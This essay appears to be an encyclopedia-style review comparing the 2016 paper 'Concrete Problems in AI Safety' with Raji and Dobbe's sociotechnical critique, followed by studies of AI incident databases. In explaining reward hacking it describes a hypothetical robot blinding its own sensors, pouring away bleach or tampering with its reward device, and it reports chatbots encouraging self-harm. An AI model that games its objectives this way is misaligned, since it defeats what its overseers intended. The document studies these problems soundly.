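# Sociotechnical reappraisals of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

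## The 2016 list of problems and the 2020 paper that revisited it

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues gave the field a practical agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sets out five technical problems about accidents in machine learning. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper posted online in 2023, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared three of the five problems with failures of AI products in real use. They concluded that the existing vocabulary captures a range of those failures, but that a fuller account must also include the people, organisations and rules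 around the software.

Raji and Dobbe accept that the 2016 terms describe something real. But the two papers differ over where an investigator should look for the causes of a failure, and so over who can prevent the next one.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a research group within Google. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a months-old research laboratory. In its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI credited the Google Brain researchers with leading the work and said that some of the problems were already in OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing learning agents. Google's publication record lists the paper as a preprint, a manuscript that authors post without waiting for peer review.

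The word "concrete" in the title was a reply to the public debate of the time, much of which concerned machines far more intelligent than people. Olah, who announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He and his co-authors thought that researchers already had enough to work on in the ordinary machine learning of 2016.

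"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents every problem on its list as a way for an accident to happen. Its overview describes an accident as a situation in which a human designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. Because this definition depends on what the designer intended, a fraud that works as the fraudster planned is not an accident, however much harm it does.

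The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident more narrowly, as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process, or make some other implementation error related to machine learning. Suppose a hospital's model performs as its developers trained it to, but a nurse misreads the output because the screen is badly laid out. The broader wording covers this case, but the narrower one arguably does not, because nobody made a machine learning error. The five problems follow the narrower wording, and much of the later criticism concerns cases like the nurse's.

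Amodei and colleagues leave aside privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. They support work on these topics but treat accidents as a separate class of problem that deserves its own attention.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts the five problems by where in the process things go wrong, and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the problems begin with a wrong objective function, the formula that scores the system's performance and that the learning process tries to maximise. If the formula is wrong, even a perfect learner with unlimited data will do harm. *Negative side effects* are harm to parts of the environment that the formula leaves out. For example, the robot knocks over a vase because the shortest route runs through it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the formula in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that is rewarded for detecting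 no mess might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through.

The discussion of side effects illustrates what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" means by a research problem. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but an office holds too many breakable things to list, so the paper considers penalising change in general. The simplest penalty is the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$, which is subtracted from the reward. This fails because the robot would then resist every change, including changes made by people in the office. A better version compares the future that the robot's actions lead to with the future that would follow if it did nothing, so that the robot is penalised only for its own effects. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while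 carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Distance is also hard to measure, because a spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as constant change, depending on how the room is described. The paper also discusses having the robot model the people around it and avoid harming their interests, but describes practical systems of that kind as a long way off.

In *scalable oversight*, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to check it, but checking takes too many resources to do often. The cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but set aside a stray phone. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything would settle most cases, but the robot cannot ask about every object, so it has to act correctly based on only a few answers.

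The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is correct, because the training data is poor or insufficient or the model is too simple for its task. *Safe exploration* means that a system learning by trial and error must avoid unacceptable harm as it learns. The robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use. Cleaning habits that work in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, and the authors worry most about a system that makes bad decisions there without giving any sign of it.

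Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to grow because reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions) was becoming more capable, agents were moving into more complex environments, and systems were gaining autonomy. On autonomy, they wrote that systems that only make recommendations to a human user typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm, whereas a system that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct.

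### A workshop paper with a confusing date

In 2020 Raji was at the University of Toronto, and Dobbe was one of the first postdoctoral researchers at the AI Now Institute at New York University. They wrote their paper for the *ICLR 2020 Workshop on Machine Learning in Real-Life (ML-IRL)*, held at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Samantha Kleinberg, one of the workshop's two organisers, circulated the call for papers in December 2019, asking for short papers and position pieces of four pages. She planned the meeting for Addis Ababa, but it took place online on 26 April 2020, according to the workshop's home page, ML-IRL (2020).

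The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in December 2023, so later writers date it differently. Dobbe cites it as a 2020 paper, while *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) lists it under 2023. The later date can make the paper look like a comment on the chatbots of 2023, which did not exist when Raji and Dobbe wrote it.

The 2020 paper can also be mistaken for a conference paper. The arXiv copy has the words "conference paper" in its page header, probably because Kleinberg required authors to use the conference's template, but the text and the comment that Raji and Dobbe attached to the posting both refer to a workshop. The difference affects how much weight to give the paper. Raji and Dobbe call their work an initial investigation, and in a few pages they could discuss only a few cases, which can show that a category misses something but not how often it does.

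Raji and Dobbe write that AI safety practitioners understood their field as the prevention of failures in which a deployed system departs unexpectedly from what its designer intended. That is close to the broad wording of the 2016 paper. They then revisit safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight. This selection happens to include one problem from each of the three places where Amodei and colleagues thought things could go wrong, so it is a fair sample of the 2016 scheme. However, Raji and Dobbe leave out reward hacking and distributional shift, so their cases do not test the 2016 account of those two problems.

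### "Sociotechnical", "deployed" and "incident"

The 2020 paper's argument depends on some terms, including "deployed system". A supermarket self-checkout might use a camera and a model to flag customers who may have failed to scan an item. This system is a prototype while engineers test the model on recorded footage. It becomes a *deployed system* once a shop switches it on for real customers.

A *sociotechnical system* is a technical artefact together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects. Dobbe's handbook chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly counts technical artefacts, human agents and institutions as parts of an AI system. On that view, the self-checkout includes the camera and the model, the attendant who comes over when the light turns red, the manager who gave her twelve tills to watch, and the shop's rule that a guard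 stops anyone the model has flagged twice.

Suppose the guard detains a customer who had paid for everything, and a local newspaper reports it. That is an *incident*, a documented event in which a system caused harm or nearly did, whatever anyone intended. An engineer who checks the logs may find that the model flagged honest customers no more often than its specification allowed. If so, the most useful fix may be to change the rule about the guard or the number of tills per attendant. It is also unclear whether the event was an accident in the 2016 sense, since it fits the broad wording but hardly fits the narrow one. If the vendor had tuned the model to drive certain customers away, the event would still be an incident but not an accident.

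Researchers use "incident" rather loosely. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from CASMI, a research centre for the safety of machine intelligence, describes databases of reported AI failures that researchers use to identify types of harm. The centre brought researchers together in January 2023 because they had no agreed definition even of "safe". A system might count as safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, or if it does less harm than whatever it replaces, so the same self-checkout can be safe by one definition and unsafe by another.

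### The missing policing example

In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe describes the 2020 paper with an example that the arXiv text lacks. He writes that he and Raji considered models that predict criminal activity. Developers might test such a model's outputs for bias and adjust them until they pass. A police department then acts on the predictions, using its own discretion, and makes more arrests in neighbourhoods that it already polices too heavily. When developers use data from those arrests to retrain the model or build another system, the bias returns in a way that no adjustment inside the model can prevent.

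The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. The workshop posted its own PDF of the paper in 2020, and that version may have contained the example. Or Dobbe may have credited the wrong paper, as his chapter cites 2018 work he wrote with three other colleagues for the last step of the loop. Without the workshop's version to compare, it is safest to credit the example to the 2022 chapter and leave it out of any summary of what Raji and Dobbe argued in 2020.

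The example challenges the 2016 claim about recommendations. A crime prediction is only a recommendation, which officers are free to ignore, but in Dobbe's account the harm comes from their use of it. Amodei and colleagues could answer that this is a question of fairness, which they had set aside. But their broad definition of an accident seems to include it, at least where the developers wanted an even-handed system and did not get one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, has an entry for the biases of PredPol, a predictive policing product, which includes Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021). Such an entry can record a pattern of harm without establishing what the developers intended.

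### The positions

Amodei and colleagues hold that researchers should state safety problems in general technical terms, because a solution might then carry over from one task to many others. Two of them, Schulman and Steinhardt, later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which adds monitoring systems and reducing deployment hazards to the agenda. Raji and Dobbe would have researchers start from documented failures and ask which of them the technical terms can explain. Dobbe has since gone further, arguing in his policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and organisations, and that nobody can design it into a model alone. Another objection concerns the definition of an accident. If a system can work exactly as its designer wished and still injure the people subject to it, the designer's intention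 may be the wrong standard for safety.

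## The case for stating safety problems in general technical terms

A designer who worries that a robot will break a vase can simply penalise it for doing so. Amodei and colleagues therefore needed a reason to study side effects, or any other problem on their list, in general terms instead of leaving it to whoever builds each robot. They give their reasons in the discussions of reward hacking and safe exploration and in the conclusion. Their most detailed example of this general approach is a penalty for changing the environment.

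### Common causes, long lists and growing autonomy

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raises and answers the objection that a bad objective function shows only that one designer did bad work and should choose a better function next time. It answers with examples from unrelated fields. In one, researchers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through random variation and selection, to evolve a circuit that would keep time. The circuit instead became a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. In another, an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which brings them still more clicks, until clicks no longer indicate which adverts people find useful.

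"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces such cases to causes that even a competent designer would face. An office robot sees only part of the office, so a reward based on what it sees is an imperfect measure of cleanliness. A measure that normally correlates with success can stop doing so once a system optimises it. For example, a robot rewarded for using up bleach might pour the bleach down the drain. Some physical device also has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with that device.

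These examples give more support for diagnosing the failures in the same way than for fixing them in the same way. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests ten remedies for reward hacking but describes several as likely to solve only part of the problem. Capping the reward can rule out rare strategies with enormous payoffs, but it doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Another remedy is careful engineering, which is roughly what the objector recommended. The paper also acknowledges that developers of the relatively simple systems of 2016 could often correct such faults without much harm. An advertising company, for instance, might lose some revenue before it replaced the faulty system.

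In discussing safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues also argue that hard-coding safe behavior works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. For example, a team that trains a robot helicopter can program it to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, whatever its learned policy (its rule for choosing actions) recommends. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

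Their alternative is to define safety by a general property, such as whether the agent can recover. A designer might let a small drone try anything while it is high enough for a person or a trusted controller to rescue it from its worst mistake. This rule covers many failures that nobody has listed. However, the designer needs either a region known to be safe or a model that predicts which actions are reversible, and a model can omit the same dangers the designer failed to imagine.

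"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges in its conclusion that ad hoc fixes had dealt with many safety problems so far, but argues that a unified approach would be needed as developers built fully autonomous systems. Its forecast about autonomy has held up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes agents that control a user's browser or whole computer, often with broad access to private files and email.

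It is less clear that new general methods are therefore needed. Casper and colleagues also judge that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods, such as monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The share is uncertain because they write "some" in one place and "many" in another, and give no count. In those incidents, though, the problem was that developers did not apply existing methods, and a better theory of side effects would not have changed that.

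General terms also allowed researchers who disagreed about how powerful AI would become to work on the same problem. Amodei and colleagues thought their focus on practical problems would help against both short-term and long-term risks. Krakovna (2016) welcomed the list for the same reason in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, an article for the Future of Life Institute. Amodei and colleagues thank her in the paper for detailed feedback, so her praise is not independent.

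### The impact penalty, worked through

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.1 for every step. The direct route takes 8 steps but runs through a vase, and the route around the vase takes 10. The robot earns 9.2 points if it breaks the vase and 9.0 if it goes around, so a robot that has learned its task perfectly will break the vase to gain 0.2 points. The designer never wanted this, but the objective function doesn't penalize breaking the vase, so even a tiny advantage makes the direct route optimal.

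The simple penalty subtracts the distance $d$ between the room's present state $s_i$ and its starting state $s_0$:

$$\text{score} = R - \lambda \, d(s_i, s_0)$$

Here $R$ is what the robot earns from the task, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to change. Let $d$ be the number of objects that have moved or broken, and let $\lambda$ be 1. The direct route now scores $9.2 - 2 = 7.2$, because both the box and the vase have changed. The longer route scores $9.0 - 1 = 8.0$, so the robot takes the longer route even though no one specified vases in its objective.

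If $\lambda$ is below 0.2, the robot still breaks the vase. If it is above 9, the robot leaves the box where it is, because the penalty for even a careful delivery exceeds the reward.

Suppose a member of staff takes her mug to the kitchen. The distance rises by 1, although the robot didn't cause the change. If the robot can bring the mug back in four steps, it loses 0.4 points and regains 1, so it does better by undoing what she did. Amodei and colleagues call the simple penalty very naive because it makes the robot resist change in this way.

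Their improved version compares the future under the robot's own policy, $\pi$, with the future under a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$:

$$\text{score} = R - \lambda \, d(s^{\pi}, s^{\pi_{null}})$$

When the outcome is uncertain, the designer compares the probabilities of the possible states. The mug ends up in the kitchen in both futures, so it adds nothing to the distance, and the robot now loses a point if it brings the mug back. The broken vase appears only in the future where the robot acts, so it still lowers the robot's score.

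The heavy box example shows how much now depends on the definition of "passive". If stopping means dropping the box, the baseline future contains a dropped box, and the robot would receive a penalty for putting it down gently, because that departs from the baseline.

Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that is inefficient but known to be safe, and letting the robot improve from there. Here, the safe policy might be to lower the box slowly and then stop. However, someone has to know what is safe for this task, which is part of the case-by-case knowledge the designer had hoped to do without.

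"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes penalising the robot's potential influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. One existing measure of influence is *empowerment*, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and the future state of its environment. Roughly, it measures how precisely the agent can control what happens.

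"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows that penalizing a robot's empowerment would not work as the measure stands. A robot that can either press or not press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million houses. If somebody writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at the maximum, even if its effect on the world is slight. The penalty could also encourage the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

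### What the formula gains and what it loses

These failures are also a reason to state the problem formally. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could identify them by reasoning, before anyone had built a robot, because readers can check what follows from an exact formula. An instruction to "be careful around the furniture" is much harder to refute.

A problem stated in general terms is also well suited to experiment. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a simulated room in which an agent must move a block past a number of vases without being told to avoid them. The goal stays the same, but the layout changes at random in every trial, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path. If an agent with an impact penalty still breaks the vases, the penalty has failed. Later tests would use real environments and then entirely new applications. The paper reports no results for these tests, so it argues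 only that the penalty is worth testing.

The larger benefit of general terms is that a solution for one system may work for others. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests training the part of a system that avoids side effects separately, over many tasks, so that developers could reuse it. Showing that this part is safe on one task might then make it easier to show the same on another. Common terms also make connections between problems easier to see. For example, asking a person to approve every risky exploratory action runs into the problem of scalable oversight, because the robot may need more approvals, or faster ones, than anyone can give.

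The same formula leaves out much of what people would want to know about a broken vase, such as who owned it, whether it was disposable or an heirloom, and whether the owner could afford another. The term $d$ measures only that the vase has changed. A designer could add weights for these other facts, but somebody would have to choose them. Somebody also has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how much breakage a faster delivery is worth. In the example, any value between 0.2 and 9 protects the vase when the detour is two steps long, but the choice would matter more with a longer detour. The mathematics does not determine whether the manufacturer, the office manager or the owner of the vase should make that choice.

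Raji and Dobbe object to this omission. They argue that the people who control a system are likely to have more money and social standing than those it affects, and can impose their priorities on everyone else. They also point to harm done in building a system, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers who label training data. An impact penalty cannot reflect this harm, because it happens before the robot starts work and is the same in both futures.

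### Whether a declared limit of scope is a fault

Amodei and colleagues treat the formula as only part of the problem. They call side effects a proxy for negative externalities, meaning harm to other people's interests, and note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They write that good methods would not replace extensive testing or designers' careful thought about how each deployed system might fail. Even their narrower definition of an accident includes implementation errors. They also call for urgent research on the topics they set aside, from privacy to policy, and note that many of these overlap with or are closely related to accidents.

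A limit of this kind is not a fault in itself. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to highlight a few problems that were ready for experiments in 2016, and a problem can meet that test without causing a large share of actual harm. Showing that the list leaves out common causes of failure therefore does not refute it. A stronger objection would be that research within the limit gives wrong answers because of what the limit excludes. That objection partly applies to the impact penalty. Researchers can learn from the simulated room without asking who owns the vases, but a company cannot responsibly set $\lambda$ for a real office without asking who owns the things in it.

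"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also has a gap that it does not acknowledge. Its survey of related work covers engineers who verify physical systems mathematically, including a successful effort on the aircraft collision avoidance system used in the United States, but it omits research on operators, managers and organisations. Yet the paper's broad definition of an accident includes harm that depends on the people who run a system, such as when a nurse misreads a badly laid out screen. The paper also observes that public discussion often uses "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. A reader could reasonably conclude that a paper with "AI safety" in its title covered the main kinds of accident, and on that reading Raji and Dobbe have a fair complaint.

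### The five headings in 2026

Ten years later, two of the five problems are still headings in the research agenda by Casper and colleagues. The other three appear only in part or under different names, in its sections on assessing, building and controlling AI systems.

| Problem in 2016 | Place in the 2026 agenda |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Has a heading, "Avoiding reward hacking and unintended consequences" |
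| Scalable oversight | Has a heading, in the section on controlling highly capable systems |
| Negative side effects | No separate heading; the phrase occurs in the discussion of how to specify a system's purpose |
| Distributional shift | No heading; unfamiliar inputs are part of the definition of robustness, but the research heading is "Adversarial Robustness" |
| Safe exploration | No heading; the closest relative is sandboxing, which limits how an agent can affect the world |

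Even where a heading survives, its meaning may have changed. In 2016, scalable oversight mainly meant using supervision sparingly. One proposed experiment would give a learning agent its reward in only 10% of trials, to see whether it could still learn nearly as fast. Casper and colleagues use the term for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, for instance by having several capable systems debate one another. They worry mainly that nobody has verified the AI systems doing the overseeing. They also warn that developers could use such techniques to build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor.

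The problems under the three missing headings are not necessarily solved. The 2026 agenda concentrates on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, Raji and Dobbe's example for safe exploration. A single agenda also shows only what its contributors could agree to prioritise, not what researchers are working on.

Casper and colleagues exclude policy research, much as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did, but they set the boundary differently. One section of their agenda, on system safety, includes whether a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its system acts on it or plays it down. Another part covers people's disagreement about how AI systems should behave, which is close to the question of who gets to set $\lambda$. There they warn, citing Dobbe among others, that technical methods for balancing different views can distract from deeper problems of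 bias and social power.

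## The case for starting from documented failures

Raji and Dobbe complain that hardly anyone had checked lists of AI safety problems against systems in real use. They direct this criticism at several research communities, including machine learning, control theory, computer security and safety engineering. They chose the 2016 list because other researchers often cited it and because its stated aim was to identify what remained to be done about accidents in modern machine learning.

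### From a definition to a case

Raji and Dobbe take a problem definition from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", find a real system that fits it, and ask what went wrong that the definition does not explain.

Raji and Dobbe begin with safe exploration. Carmakers collect data on public roads to improve their driving software, and Raji and Dobbe treat this as exploration because bystanders can die while the system is still learning. Their cases are the fatal crashes of an Uber test car and a Tesla. They then try two more terms from technical safety research, "absent supervision", which they use to mean that nobody planned for a driver who was unable to step in, and "safe interruptibility", which means that a person can stop the system. Both terms seem to fit only at first, because Uber's managers had a way to check on their test drivers but rarely used it, and the Tesla driver could have taken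 control but did not. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safety features mattered less than whether people used them.

They treat the other two problems in the same way.

| Problem | 2016 wording | Case chosen | What Raji and Dobbe say was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Ensuring that "exploratory actions in RL agents don't lead to negative or irrecoverable consequences" (RL is reinforcement learning) | Fatal crashes of an Uber test car and a Tesla | Whether drivers, operators and managers use the safeguards they have |
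| Negative side effects | An objective function that "ignores other aspects of the (potentially very large) environment" | The Netflix Prize privacy lawsuit; the labour and personal data that go into models | Unequal power between those who control a system and those it affects; harm done in building it |
| Scalable oversight | The designer can evaluate the true objective, "but it is too expensive to do so frequently" | IBM Watson's cancer adviser at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center | Substitute objectives and data that leave out clinical context; whether the task suits machine learning at all |

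The cases fit the definitions less closely than this method requires. Raji and Dobbe define safe exploration as limiting harm from an algorithm's learning process, including the collection of training examples. The 2016 definition requires "exploratory actions", which a test car does not take when it runs fixed software and records data for later. Raji and Dobbe also extend scalable oversight to objectives that are "nebulous", whereas Amodei and colleagues assume the designer knows the objective or can at least check it. The Netflix lawsuit concerned privacy, which the 2016 paper sets aside.

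Amodei and colleagues could therefore reply that their definitions do not explain these cases because the cases fall outside them. But if testing on public roads is not exploration, none of the five problems clearly covers the decision to test there, even though such testing exposes strangers to an unfinished system.

### The three themes

Raji and Dobbe draw three themes for discussion from their cases. The first is that researchers should study errors in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory. They claim that safety problems are often most pronounced and easiest to address during task design, specification, construction, validation, integration and maintenance. Researchers working on the impact penalty, for example, would test a formula in a simulated room and also study the teams that install the penalty in warehouse robots. They would find out whether the robots' sensors can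 detect glass and whether anyone repeats the tests after a software update. The claim that problems are easiest to address at these stages is plausible, but Raji and Dobbe do not compare the alternatives.

The second theme is that researchers should validate safety problems inductively, by reasoning from real cases. This could mean stating a problem in theory and then checking it against cases. For example, a group working on safe interruptibility would find out early whether people press the stop button, and would revise the problem if they didn't. Inductive validation could also mean deriving the problems and safeguards from cases. The text supports both readings, since its recommendations include both validation and safeguards "developed inductively".

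The weakness of the more demanding reading is that it leaves out failures that have not happened yet. Amodei and colleagues chose their problems partly because they expected those problems to grow as systems gained autonomy. A researcher in 2016 who studied only documented failures would have found few autonomous agents to learn from. Checking a theory against documented cases avoids this weakness and is compatible with most of the 2016 programme.

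The third theme is the role of people other than the designer. Raji and Dobbe want different stakeholders to deliberate over safety requirements for systems in public spaces and sensitive fields, with "meaningful forms of dissent" for the communities affected. A research project on self-driving cars would then need people who can run interviews and public consultations, and residents of a test area might be able to refuse the test. Raji and Dobbe do not explain how to settle disagreements, such as those between residents who want no test cars and disabled people who hope to use them.

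The 2020 paper offers a diagnosis but no replacement definitions. A researcher who accepts its criticism of scalable oversight will not find a revised version of the problem to work on or an experiment to try. That is reasonable for a short workshop paper, but it makes the proposal harder to test than an impact penalty, because it is not clear what result would count against a "socio-technical framing".

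### What a few chosen cases can show

A single case of managers neglecting a safeguard proves that a vocabulary is incomplete if no term in it describes that neglect. This holds however rare such managers are and however Raji and Dobbe found the case.

How the cases were selected matters a great deal for any claim about which causes are common. Suppose organisational failings contribute to 10% of harmful AI failures. Three cases drawn at random would all involve such failings only once in a thousand draws ($0.1^3 = 0.001$), but an author who reads 100 reports can expect to find ten such cases and needs only three. Raji and Dobbe do not describe how they searched, so their cases are compatible with such failings being either rare or common. Even if three randomly drawn cases all involved organisational failings, a researcher could rule out only a true share below about 37%, at the 95% confidence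 level.

The availability of records also affects which cases are studied. The crashes and the Watson project left detailed official reports that covered management as well as technology. Most AI failures leave only a few news stories. Organisational causes may therefore be unusually common in Raji and Dobbe's cases, or they may be just as common elsewhere and nobody has looked for them.

They write in their conclusion that the reported causes of many of these cases are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction". This may be a fair description of the cases they chose, but a claim about AI failures in general would need a much larger sample.

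### The 283-case study

Two years later, Raji returned to documented failures with such a sample. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI, from fairness to loss of control, tend to assume that the systems work, but many do not. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, for example, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit cases as fraud.

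The study began with over 800 cases in a repository known as AIAAIC, a spreadsheet to which journalism professionals contribute. Raji and colleagues kept a case if someone claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm was due to a failure of that technology. This left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each case with the element or cause that had failed, then met to merge and regroup the tags between rounds of tagging. The result was four groups of failures:

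- *Impossible tasks* are tasks that no model could do. Nothing about a person's face reveals criminality, and the accurate crime records that predictive policing would need do not exist.
- *Engineering failures* include poor design, poor implementation and missing safety features. Idaho built a formula to set assistance limits for people with developmental disabilities, but errors in the historical records had forced its developers to discard two-thirds of them first.
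- *Post-deployment failures* arise from changing conditions, deliberate attacks or uses that the designers did not plan for. In one year, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.
- *Communication failures* are false or misleading claims about what a product can do. ScaleFactor, a start-up, sold AI bookkeeping to small businesses while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

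The study supports the theme of engineering practice much better than the 2020 paper could. The Idaho formula failed because of a step that a theoretical account of objectives and learning would barely cover. The impossible tasks also extend the 2016 scheme, which sorts problems by where a designer goes wrong in pursuing a task. If the data cannot answer the question, neither a better objective function nor closer oversight will help, and the remedy is to abandon the product.

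However, the study also shows that the classification depends a lot on who does it. The Uber and Tesla crashes were labeled as safe exploration problems in 2020 and as missing safety features in 2022. IBM's cancer projects moved from scalable oversight to impossible tasks, and also appear under misleading claims. These labels can all be defensible, because one event can have several causes, but a count that assigns each failure a single cause would depend heavily on the classification scheme.

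The study cannot test Raji and Dobbe's argument about organisations, because the authors concentrated on how the technology itself was connected to the failure and set aside "infrastructural or environmental 'meta' failures". That phrase does not mention organisations, but it would seem to cover managers who neglect a safety procedure. Any count of organisational causes among the 283 cases would therefore be too low. The exclusion is not strict, however, since the discussion of missing safety features cites Uber's "inadequate safety culture". A fair test would have to include the 500 or more cases that the filter removed. The authors do not report how many of those they dropped for each reason, or how many of the 283 fall into each group.

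About a third of the repository's cases passed the filter, so the reported harm in those cases was due to a failure of the technology. The comparison is rough, but a third is far from "hardly ever", even if many of these failures also had organisational causes.

### Incident databases and their biases

The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to figures from an MIT tracker reproduced in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its entries come mostly from the news, and journalists rarely know why a system failed, so the database is of limited use for counting causes.

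Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to fill the gap with expert judgement. McGregor had started the database. Their annotators first record the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always reveal. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal, infer which methods the system probably used, and infer from those what probably went wrong. They mark each label as "known" or "potential".

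The first trial covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and produced an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. Annotators marked slightly more than half of all labels as only "potential". Since the goals were nearly always known, the share of uncertain labels among the methods and causes was probably closer to 60%. Early mistakes could also carry over into later labels, because annotators use earlier labels as evidence.

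The scheme covers only technical causes, so it cannot show how often organisations are at fault. Pittaras and McGregor recognise that incidents typically have several kinds of cause and that safety also requires organisational processes, and they planned to add other perspectives. Progress seems to have been slow. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and reported that none had expert labels of this speculative kind. That is hard to reconcile with the 41 from 2022, but it suggests that the labels had not spread through the database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) still describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent" and mentions one attempt to have language models infer candidate causes from incident reports.

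Companies have supplied little of the missing detail. The database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the editors' definition of a response. In the few that did, companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learnt.

Richards and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe discuss, the first in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural, because public investigators had published detailed reports. The comparison supports Raji and Dobbe's view that close study of a failure reveals causes beyond the software. It also shows why nobody has been able to extend their method to a thousand incidents.

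Richards and colleagues provide some support for the theme of wider stakeholders. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed, allowing more than one group per incident. Members of the public, harmed in ordinary civic activities that they could not opt out of, appeared in 39% of incidents, and users of the systems in 35%. A safety process that consulted only users would overlook many of the people harmed in these incidents. Richards and colleagues emphasise that these figures describe the database, not AI harm in general.

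Several biases affect which incidents are recorded. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events. Volunteers submit only a small fraction of the published stories, and nearly all the stories they submit are in English. A few people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. In a count by *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla and Facebook each account for about 6% of incidents, which could reflect dangerous products, large numbers of users or the interests of journalists. The paper also warns that submitters and reviewers classify similar events differently.

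The categories can also hide differences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two vehicle collisions that a taxonomy might file under the same harm and technical cause, distributional shift. In one, the vehicle failed to detect that another was braking, and in the other, it failed to understand a stop sign. An engineer would need to know the difference to prevent either from happening again.

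Even a database with perfect labels would not give the probability of failure, because nobody knows how many systems are in use, as *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) notes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three quantities that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

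$$N = r \times E \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $r$ is the share of harmful events that anyone records, $E$ is exposure (how much people use the systems), and $h$ is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. If $N$ doubles, the systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database contained two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025. From usage figures and OpenAI's published data, the researchers estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these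 estimates, the rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%, even though their number grew and recorded incidents rose sixfold.

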